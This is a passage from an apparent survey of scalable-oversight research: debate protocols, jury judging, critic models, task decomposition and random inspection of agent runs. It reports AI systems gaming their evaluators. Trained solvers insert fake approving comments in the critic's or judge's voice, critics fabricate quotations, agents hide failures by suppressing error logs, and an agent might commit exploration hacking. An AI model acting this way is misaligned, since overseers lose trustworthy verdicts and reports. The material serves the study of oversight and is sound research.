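Another response is to use several judges. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) shows in theory that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper argues that a jury could reduce this risk if its members are diverse enough not to share errors.

Extra judges with the same blind spots add little, just as extra critics do. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time reach 78.4% by majority vote if they err independently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between errors made by copies of the same model, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The correlation was about 0.95 for the Qwen3 models on one test and about 0.7 for the MiniMax models. Under the paper's statistical model, three such judges would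 reach only 70.4% with a correlation of 0.7, and 70.0% with 0.95. Juries drawn from different model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 83 cases in which a specialised judging model had been confidently wrong and gave them to three language models. In 82 of the cases, their median verdict was the same wrong answer. None of the juries it tested reliably beat its best member.

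Carro and colleagues tested juries of human judges on their debates. The accuracy of majority votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and when confident judges were given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The weighted vote was the most accurate method tried with human judges, but both gains came more from the debate than from the voting. Individual judges in the same combined data were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, so majority voting added about one point and weighting about four. Letting people discuss the case afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

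Expanding a jury of model judges from three to seven made no significant difference. Discussion among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 mainly produced conformity. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Minority judges gave up right answers 26% of the time and corrected wrong ones 18% of the time. Requiring a unanimous verdict lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

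In mixed juries of seven judges drawn from five models, by contrast, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% (p = 0.006), and judges in the minority were more likely to change their minds when they were wrong than when they were right. This supports the argument for diversity, but the judges also had different invented personal backgrounds, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped. The debaters hadn't trained against any of these juries, and a debater that was trained against one could search for errors its members still shared.

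### Why gains from hidden text do not carry over

In the story experiments, unaided judges were close to guessing and could usually understand a verified quotation, so almost any relevant quotation could improve their verdict. By contrast, a judge who can't solve a physics problem already has the whole problem, and may need the ability they lack to decide which of two solutions is right. They may also have been right before the debate began, in which case a persuasive argument for the other answer can only do harm.

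The gaps in observation and ability overlap when a critic can produce evidence that is hard to find but easy to check. Elasky's critics helped by supplying inputs that made programs fail and by pointing out contradictions in the puzzles. When no such evidence exists, the judge has to weigh one argument against another, and the results are small or mixed.

Someone who reviews an AI agent's work will usually have seen less than the agent and be less able to judge what they do see. The user in the CUDA example hasn't seen the command history and may not know what an empty folder implies. Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge, Gemma 7B, was in a similar position, since it couldn't read the article and had little ability to follow arguments about it. Debate helped the stronger judges on those questions, but Gemma 7B did no better than when it answered with neither the article nor a debate. All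 four judges did best when they could read the article themselves.

The effects of the two gaps also multiply. Suppose a critic finds and quotes the decisive line in 90% of hidden failures, and the judge understands its significance in 80% of those cases. The debate then exposes 72% of the failures. In the earlier calculation for the CUDA agent, making honest logging the better strategy requires exposing 67% of failures if the judge ignores the critic's silence and 80% if the judge takes silence as reassurance, so 72% is enough only in the first case.

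## What happens when models are trained to win debates

The 72% in that calculation applies to a critic and a judge before any agent has been trained against them. Training could raise or lower the figure. An agent that loses whenever it hides a failure may stop hiding failures, or may learn which failures the judge tends to excuse. Tests on fixed arguments can't show which will happen, because their debaters had little or no chance to learn a particular judge's weaknesses.

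### Training against a judge alone

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured what happens without a critic. Small language models solved school mathematics problems. A judge model that couldn't see the answer key scored how likely each answer was to be right, and that score was the reward. In one pairing, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained against a judge with 3 billion. After 150 training steps, the judge accepted 90% of the model's answers to new problems, up from 69%, but the share of right answers went from 61% to 59%. The model was capable of improving, since its accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6) when Wang used the true answers as the reward instead.

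One accepted solution added up the pictures that three children had drawn. It correctly calculated 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge here, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored it 0.82. A critic would only have needed to point to the last sum to expose the mistake. The solution is an example of judge hacking, which is reward hacking that exploits the judge's errors. The judges made such errors before training began, and training made the models produce more of the answers that triggered them.

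### Early results with hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) provided the first clear sign that training debaters could help a judge. Using science-fiction stories from earlier experiments, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to argue for assigned answers before a judge that couldn't read the stories. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts.

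At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each one and recorded how confident the judge became in the debater's side. Training then made the more successful speech more likely. The debater's estimated chance of beating an average version of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

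Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had before training. Trained consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech had already appeared in their first. The debaters' success also carried over to an unmodified GPT-4o judge they had never trained against, with a correlation of 0.98 between their win rates under the two judges. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so they had probably learned some tricks that worked on only one judge.

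Rebuttal added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% of the time when it read side-by-side speeches from two consultants who had not seen each other's speeches. It was as accurate after one round of debate as after two. The judge seems to have benefited mainly from seeing the evidence for both answers, as in the earlier experiments with untrained debaters.

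Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers, so their training could improve a debater's arguments but not its choice of answer. A developer who plans to run an agent without debate after training needs the agent to give better answers.

### The same model with and without a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate has that effect. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF but takes its rewards from an AI judge. The researchers trained a model roughly as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems resembling those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students.

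The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the researchers kept it frozen, so it could not learn from the debates. On its own it solved about two-thirds of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers compared these formats:

- **A:** Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. There is no critic.
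- **AB:** Bob reads Alice's solution and writes a short critique before the judge decides.
- **ABA:** Alice also writes a reply to Bob's critique.

One model plays both Alice and Bob, with different instructions, and learns from both roles. Each can reason privately before writing. The judge votes eight times on every solution, and each debater's reward is its share of the votes. If Alice wins six, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

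The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison run where they rewarded Alice directly for being right. That run gives a rough upper limit on how well training on a judge's verdicts could work.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (A) | 72.6% | Accuracy declines |
| Judge with a critic (AB) | 74.7% | Accuracy holds up through many more steps |
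| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). This percentage is uncertain because the score for the true answers comes from a single run. The researchers estimated a 99.87% chance that debate had the higher peak, but they call this estimate overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent evidence.

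The results after the peak matter more, because a developer who has no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. It declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. Comparing the two methods at their peaks therefore makes the one without a critic look better than it is.

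Some of the delay may be due to the training setup rather than to anything Bob wrote. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two players, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Alice therefore had less opportunity per step to learn how to fool the judge.

### What Alice and Bob learned

The transcripts give a more direct reason to think the critic helped. When Alice was trained without Bob, the critic, she learned to add comments to her solutions in the voice of the critic or the judge, praising her own work. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

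In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. A colleague learns at lunch that letter 8 has been typed, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice answered 128, but the correct answer is 704. She had assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, although the secretary might already have typed it or the boss might deliver it later. Her solution then had an imaginary Bob declare the logic sound and an imaginary judge call it easy to follow, and the real judge accepted it.

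These impersonations did not appear late in debate training, when a real critic could contradict them. Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but she had to defend her work against specific objections. In one debate, she found a lower limit for a quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. Bob pointed out that the equation has only one real solution at that value, while the problem needs three. The judge checked this and ruled against Alice.

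Bob also learned less helpful habits. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did, even when he was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He received more reward for getting them rejected. He complained about ambiguous wording, such as a problem that didn't specify real or complex numbers. In one debate, he accused Alice of contradicting herself in a correct solution, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

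Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give convincing wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and with or without a critic, she reached about the same peak accuracy as she had without the instruction. The judge again stayed more reliable with a critic. They describe this as a relatively mild test, since an instruction is easier to train away than a learned habit of deception.

### Weaker judges and overbearing critics

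To test whether a weaker judge needs more help, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written answer to fewer than 50 words. With these limits, it could rarely have solved a problem on its own. Its verdicts deteriorated fastest with no critic, more slowly with a critique, and slowest when Alice could also reply. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. When she could reply, she was nearly as accurate as she had been under the stronger judge with only a critique. The stronger judge gained nothing from a reply because the critique had already kept its verdicts reliable.

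With the weakened judge, Bob relied mainly on bluffs. He made up quotations from Alice's solution or claimed that she had misread the question, and he used bold type and capitals for emphasis. The judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, she could point out the false claims, though she also started using capitals. Software could easily catch the made-up quotations by checking each one against Alice's text, as it did with the stories.

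Length was a more serious problem. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew until he won on almost every problem, because wordy objections swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and replies, and penalized players for exceeding them. Bob could still occasionally dominate at 150 words, but Alice's accuracy remained stable. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some such way.

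Under a 150-word limit, a debater can quote the line of a log in which an agent switched off error messages, but may not have room to explain why three harmless-looking commands together deleted a backup. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a subtle error may need a longer explanation than the limit allows.

It is less clear how far a judge can safely fall behind the model it oversees. Kenton and colleagues expect judge hacking to worsen when the judge is weaker than the model. Wang found that the quality of the judge's own verdicts predicted how badly it would be fooled during training. In two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if the gap between judge and model were the explanation. But nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the models they judged, and 12 pairings were too few to tell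 whether verdict quality or the gap was the better explanation.

### Why similar studies disagree

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions before a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge rejected correct solutions increasingly often. When the critic had two turns, it learned to approve the solution in the first and reject it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

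A solver can become more accurate while the judge's verdicts get worse, because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. Suppose a judge first accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and a hostile critic later lowers these rates to 20% and 5%. Right solutions still receive more reward on average, so the solver still learns to produce them. But anyone who relied on the verdicts would now reject 80% of the right solutions.

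Several differences in design could explain why Bob did less damage at Google DeepMind. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model had largely mastered before training, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. A critic that reviews mostly correct solutions has few real errors to report, so it can win often only by attacking good work. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and short critiques. Their critic also spoke last in the AB format, so speaking last cannot be the whole explanation. When they removed the word limit, their critic came to dominate the game too, so in both studies an unrestricted critic tended to exploit the judge.

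A third study raises the question of whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training in 2026 by generating many candidate arguments and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which took about 52,500 calls and cost around $500. The researchers could then strengthen the solver or the critic separately by selecting from more of its attempts.

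The main experiments covered 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy, because the judge preferred persuasive mistakes. Adding a critic reversed this effect. Letting the solver reply helped further on programming questions and puzzles but hurt on proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate. Selecting stronger critiques did not significantly improve results over using ordinary ones.

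Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that debate with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic, and concluded that the critic must be trained alongside Alice. Differences in method could explain much of this disagreement.

| Study | How the solver adapts | How the critic adapts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Training over many problems | Trains with the solver, up to 150 words | Judge stays reliable for longer, and accuracy holds up |
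| Wells and colleagues | Training over many problems | Trains with the solver, much longer turns | Accuracy rises while the judge gets worse |
| Arcadia Alignment | Selection among attempts at one question | Selection, or none | A critic helps, and a stronger one adds no clear gain |

Selection can only find arguments that the model already produces fairly often, and it starts afresh with each question, whereas training can carry a trick from one question to thousands of others. The Google DeepMind results suggest that this difference matters a great deal. Rewards from the judge rose almost as much on new problems as on the training problems, while rewards for true answers carried over less well. A solver can add a comment in the voice of an approving judge to any solution, but mathematical skills tend to be specific to a type of problem. A fixed critic may catch the first persuasive mistakes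 but fail once the solver has learned what the critic overlooks.

Arcadia Alignment calls the comparison between ordinary and stronger critics inconclusive. The critics could not reason privately, so they sometimes listed several supposed flaws, withdrew them, and lost the judge's trust before reaching a real flaw. Picking the strongest critiques also made the estimates noisier, which could have hidden a small benefit.

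### Errors in plain sight

In the mathematics experiments, the judge could read the whole problem and all of Alice's visible solution. Bob had no extra records to consult, so any mistake he exposed was already on the page. These experiments therefore test whether debate can compensate for a judge's limited ability and attention, but they do not directly test whether it reveals facts that the judge cannot observe.

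Arnesen and colleagues hid the source from the judge, but both debaters had an intact copy and software verified their quotations. In a closer test for the CUDA agent, the agent would choose what to log, the critic would have the command history, and the judge would see only the report, the log and any lines the critic quotes. Researchers could then train the agent and the critic, and measure whether the agent hides fewer failures and whether it learns to damage the history as well.

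Such a test might be easier for the judge in one respect, because an empty folder where the CUDA compiler should be comes much closer to settling the dispute than an error in reasoning does. When Bob showed that a step in Alice's reasoning was wrong, her final answer could still be right, so the judge had to solve the problem alone.

### Using debate in a safety case

Better accuracy on mathematics is not enough to justify trusting an agent with real work. The developer would need a safety case, which is the reasoning and evidence that a system will do no serious harm in a given role. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They consider the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

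Their case depends on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the company uses the agent.
4. The company can tolerate the errors that remain.

Showing that training has stopped producing improvements is not enough to establish the first claim. An agent might deliberately avoid a winning argument so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a critic that knew how to uncover suppressed error messages could leave them out of every debate, and the reward would look stable. Buhl and colleagues therefore want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the agent isn't passing up much higher rewards. One of their suggestions is to train the critic further while the other debater stays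 fixed, to see whether the critic finds new attacks. They say nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees.

The experiments by Kenton and colleagues bear only partly on this claim. They matched versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training, and the win rates were fairly steady after about 40% of it. This suggests that the players' behaviour had stabilised, but not that they were playing as well as they could. The wrong-answer instructions did not test exploration hacking either, because an instructed model has no evident reason to protect its behaviour from training.

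The second claim requires good human input, since debaters can learn to exploit a judge's consistent mistakes. Buhl and colleagues propose testing judges in trial debates on questions with known answers, and expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They also need a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. They have prover-estimator debate in mind, which none of the training experiments used.

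A result from Google DeepMind suggests that the judge could be the bottleneck, because a critic can detect a wrong solution and still fail to convince the judge. In separate runs, the researchers used the true answers to train Bob against a fixed Alice, and he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

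Even at her best, Alice still got about a quarter of new problems wrong after debate training. Most of these errors reflect the difficulty of the problems, since training on true answers left 23% wrong. But Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so a mistake counts against the agent's honesty even if it wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

These experiments support the third claim most directly. Buhl and colleagues would keep training the agent while the company uses it, with debates about its answers and actions, so that new kinds of work don't slowly change its behaviour. This is safe only if continued training does not teach the agent to fool the judge. Alice learned to do so when trained without a critic, and the critic delayed this considerably. However, her new problems came from the same collection as her training problems, whereas an agent at work would meet unfamiliar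 tasks. If those tasks involved records the judge never saw, each update could reward the same hidden failure again.

The fourth claim depends on the setting, so experiments with mathematics problems provide little evidence about it. Buhl and colleagues imagine the agent working in an offline data centre for 12 hours at a time, after which the company resets the machines. The agent sends back a research paper, which the company uses only if it passes several separate debates. How much error is acceptable depends on how much harm one bad decision can do and how many decisions the agent makes before it is next trained. If each decision could waste at most an hour of a researcher's time and the company retrained the agent after every 100 decisions, at most 100 hours would be lost between updates. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the agent chooses its errors to do as much combined harm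 as possible. The argument no longer applies if a single error can do too much harm, for example by deleting the company's only copy of its data.

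## Critic models, task decomposition and fuller inspection

Running several debates on every research paper could be expensive, and simpler help for the evaluator might work just as well. Help can add facts the evaluator lacks, such as a listing of the CUDA folder. It can direct attention to facts the evaluator already has, such as an error message on line 3,140 of a log. It can also explain reasoning, such as why an empty folder means that CUDA is missing.

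| Method | Adds facts | Directs attention | Supplies reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic that sees only what the evaluator sees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Critic that can read the full record or run tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Splitting the task into parts | Only if a part looks for them | Yes | Yes |
| Full logs for the evaluator | Yes | No | No |
| Full inspection of a random sample | Yes, for the sample | No | No |
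| Tools that read a model's internal states | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Debate | Only if a debater has access to them | Yes | Yes |

### Critics and planted errors

A critic can work without a debate by listing flaws for the evaluator, with no reply from the system it criticises. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to do this for summaries of short texts. To ensure some summaries were flawed, they asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect error and to record what it was. Other people then listed every problem they could find, with or without eight critiques from the model.

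People found the planted error 45% of the time with the critic model's critiques and 27% without. The people who had planted the errors judged about the same share of the criticisms valid in both conditions (71% and 73%), but the assisted group wrote more criticisms, so it also made more invalid ones. Both groups had no time limit and could read the whole text, so the critic gave them no facts they didn't already have.

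Saunders and colleagues also found that models can recognise a bad answer without being able to say what is wrong with it. They chose between two answers using either the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether an answer had flaws or the severity of the flaws it described. Using the yes-or-no judgement led to better choices, and the gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. This also matters for debate, because a judge can act only on what the critic says.

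OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed programs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered programs, and the researchers used those ratings to train CriticGPT through RLHF.

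CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the programs themselves, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as thorough and had fewer invented bugs.

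The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and the reviewers had read its critique.

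McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that planted bugs differ from the errors models make naturally, and that their programs were short. They also did not test whether ratings made with a critic's help train a better model. The later experiments on debate training tested this for mathematics.

### Critics that can run the code

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to CriticGPT that reviews code for OpenAI's Codex and can search the whole codebase and run programs. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. A critic that runs programs can learn facts that are not in the text it was given, for example when it tries to start the CUDA compiler and the computer cannot find it.

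Developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so Trębacz and colleagues accept that theirs will miss some bugs. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

If a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5, the reviewer should comment only if it is at least 23% sure the comment is correct. A rule like this makes the reviewer pleasant to use but makes a lack of comments weaker evidence that the code is sound. During training, OpenAI prefers checks that catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms.

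Inside OpenAI, authors change their code after about 53% of the reviewer's comments. For code written entirely by Codex, the figure is 46%. These figures suggest that the comments are useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. The reviewer and the code-writing system use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computation, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code.

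In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) directly measured the bugs missed by CrossAudit, Dong's own system. CrossAudit has a model from one company review work by another company's model. In the test, faulty programs passed the tests the reviewer could see but failed hidden ones. One review flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight independent reviews together flagged 30.0%, but they also flagged 16.0% of correct programs.

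That is far below the two-thirds a critic needs in the CUDA example, even with a judge who ignores its silence. But these cases were difficult because the visible tests had already caught the obvious bugs. Of the 57 faulty programs that three kinds of reviewer all missed, two AI raters judged that 44 had failed on behaviour the instructions never specified, and a debater would struggle to prove those faults too.

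Dong also tested reports of scientific results. Software traced every number in a report to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that were inconsistent with their results file or log, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in the report, the results file and the log. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25. Checking quotations against a record therefore needs to be paired with checking whether the record itself makes sense, which a critic in a debate could do.

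### Evaluators who expect the system to be right

People who review an AI system's work often know that it usually succeeds. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied evaluators in this position. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received GPT-4's list of points to investigate.

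The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people who accepted all of its answers without doing any research would have done at least as well.

Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it, which is the same inference as taking a log without errors as a sign of success. GPT-4's list of suggestions did not help much with this. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

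A debater would have had a reason to find the contradicting fact and show them. Recchia and colleagues tried a simple form of this in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5. People who could only chat with the model were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also read an argument for each answer and 75% for the model alone. The opposing arguments had no rebuttals, so the experiment gives little evidence about a full debate.

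In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind varied the kind of help people received when checking the accuracy of sentences written by the Gemini model. An AI fact-checker had already checked each sentence, and the researchers focused on the 280 for which its confidence was lowest. On these, the fact-checker was right about 60% of the time, while people without help were right 69.3% of the time.

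Showing people the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy to 73.3% (p = 0.023). Adding its reasoning and verdict removed the overall benefit, because people also followed the verdict when it was wrong. Another group saw a case for each verdict, much like a debate without rebuttals. They showed no sign of trusting the AI too much, but they did no better than people without help. Jain and colleagues suggest that they may have ignored both cases.

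Quotations also accounted for most of the benefit in the story experiments, so a debate might help more if the judge read the verified evidence before the arguments. But the benefit may not last. In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at the task, and the quotations no longer helped them. The full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than they were when working alone. A developer would have to retest any form of help, including debate, as judges gain experience.

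### Splitting the task into parts

A model can help a person judge a large piece of work in smaller pieces, instead of pointing out its flaws. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version of this called iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by putting easier ones to a model. The developer trains the model to imitate the answers the person gives with its help, and the person then uses the improved model to answer harder questions. With unlimited training, the model would behave like an enormous tree of people, each handling a small question and consulting others.

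Recursive reward modelling applies a similar idea to ratings. A developer first trains assistants on tasks that people can evaluate, then uses those assistants to help people evaluate harder tasks. McAleese and colleagues describe a critic as the first step of this process. The process works only if evaluating the assistance is simpler than evaluating the original task, as Saunders and colleagues put it.

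An evaluator who splits a task into parts can miss a fact that none of the parts examines. Suppose a user wants to know whether the CUDA agent did its job and divides this into three questions: whether the driver installed, whether the log is free of errors, and whether the report is consistent with the log. Honest assistants answer yes to all three, and the user concludes that all is well, but nobody asked whether the agent had switched off error messages or whether the CUDA folder was empty.

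*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* shows that if a claim has *J* requirements and at least one is broken, checking one at random exposes the fault with probability at least 1/*J*. With 20 requirements and one fault, a single check finds the fault 5% of the time, and ten different checks find it half the time. But each additional check also increases the chance of rejecting good work by mistake. If a person does each check correctly 98% of the time and rejects the work after any failed check, good work passes all 20 checks only 67% of the time.

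These figures hold only if the broken requirement is on the list. If nobody lists "the compiler exists", no number of checks will reveal that the compiler is missing. Debate rewards a critic for adding the missing requirement, but the critic has to think of it and prove that it was broken.

Debate can also reduce the checking that decomposition requires. In the prime-counting example, Alice split her claim into parts and Bob chose which part to examine. Similarly, an opponent who knows which of the 20 requirements is broken can point the judge straight to it. Without such an opponent, the evaluator has to combine separate judgements, which may be unreliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined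 verdict was unreliable.

### Full logs and random inspection

Showing the evaluator the full log works only for short tasks. For longer tasks, a critic can read the full log, and debate then narrows the log to the few lines in dispute. An agent's written reasoning can still mislead the critic, as it seems to have misled the monitor in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation. Records of commands and files are harder for an agent to slant than its explanations, as long as the agent cannot alter those records.

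A developer can also inspect a few runs completely and leave the rest to ordinary ratings. Take the CUDA example again, with a 50% chance that the installation succeeds and a user who thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure. After the agent finishes, the developer inspects a randomly chosen share *f* of its runs. An inspected run receives its true value, minus a fine *F* if the agent hid a failure. Honest logging still earns an average of 3.5, while hiding errors earns

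$$0.5 \times 11 + 0.5\,[\,f(-5-F) + (1-f)(-2)\,] = 4.5 - f(1.5 + 0.5F)$$

Honest logging is the better strategy when *f* is greater than 2/(3 + *F*).

| Fine for a hidden failure | Share of runs to inspect | How often an agent that always hides errors pays the fine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 67% | 1 run in 3 |
| 7 | More than 20% | 1 run in 10 |
| 17 | More than 10% | 1 run in 20 |
| 37 | More than 5% | 1 run in 40 |
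| 197 | More than 1% | 1 run in 200 |

Without a fine, the developer has to inspect two-thirds of runs. A critic must prove the same share of hidden failures when the judge ignores its silence. The critic's threshold rises to 80% when a careful judge takes that silence into account. The threshold for random inspection does not rise, because the lack of a complaint about a run nobody inspected is no reason to trust it.

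Heavier fines let the developer inspect fewer runs, but they make training harder. At the bottom of the table, the agent receives no fine in most batches of training and then suddenly loses about 200 points. A mistaken accusation takes away just as many points, and could teach an honest agent to avoid tasks that might go wrong. If inspectors find only half of the hidden failures, they have to inspect twice as many runs. The agent must also be unable to tell which runs the developer will inspect, or to destroy the record before the inspection.

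The penalty should apply directly to the inspected run. If the developer instead trains a reward model that sees only the user's log, the model will give every silent log a lower score, including logs from an agent that sensibly stopped after installing the driver.

### Dividing a budget between cheap and costly ratings

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between a few accurate labels and many unreliable ones. They trained a strong language model to classify text, first on cheap labels from a small model and then on correct labels that cost ten times as much. They priced a correct label at $1 in an invented currency. In their main example, the best use of the money depended on the budget:

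- **Up to $64:** spend everything on cheap labels.
- **About $256 to $512:** buy many cheap labels and some correct ones.
- **$1,024 or more:** buy only correct labels.

The mixed strategy works because cheap labels teach the model roughly what the task is, and correct labels then refine it. This is encouraging for sampled inspection, but the same budgets do not apply there, because the cheap labels came from a weaker model that had the same text, not from evaluators with a partial view, and no agent was trying to exploit their errors. Buying more ratings from users who see the same incomplete log would not correct the error they share.

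At some budgets, Mallen and Belrose got better results by buying correct labels for the examples about which the partly trained model was least certain. Jain and colleagues used a similar rule, accepting the AI fact-checker's confident verdicts and sending the rest to people. The fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time, and the combination reached 91.3% when people could see the fact-checker's evidence. Neither rule alone is safe against concealment, because a model would confidently judge a well-hidden failure to be a success, so at least some inspections should be random.

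Later events can provide a kind of inspection that takes less work. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) trains a critic for coding agents partly on whether the code they write survives. This outcome may reveal faults that nobody noticed during review, but it is known only late. The paper also warns that relying on the critic's score alone could lead to reward hacking.

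Random inspection is particularly useful alongside debate because it can measure how many hidden failures the critic misses. If inspectors find 100 hidden failures and the critic had exposed 80 of them, the critic's true detection rate is probably between 72% and 88%, so the sample doesn't show whether it exceeds the 80% needed with a careful judge. If agents hide failures in only 1% of runs, finding 100 hidden failures would take about 10,000 inspections.

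### Tools that read a model's internal states

Transparency tools examine the calculations inside a model, so they could reveal facts that no log contains, such as whether the agent internally represented the installation as failed when it reported success. Hubinger considers a form of amplification in which a person, helped by an earlier version of the model, regularly inspects the new version for deception. He thinks the inspections must start early, because a model that has learned to deceive may also learn to hide the signs. He doubts that tools used only after training would catch a model that was actively trying to evade them. Wen and colleagues' probe failed on a model trained with RLHF, which gives some support to this doubt.

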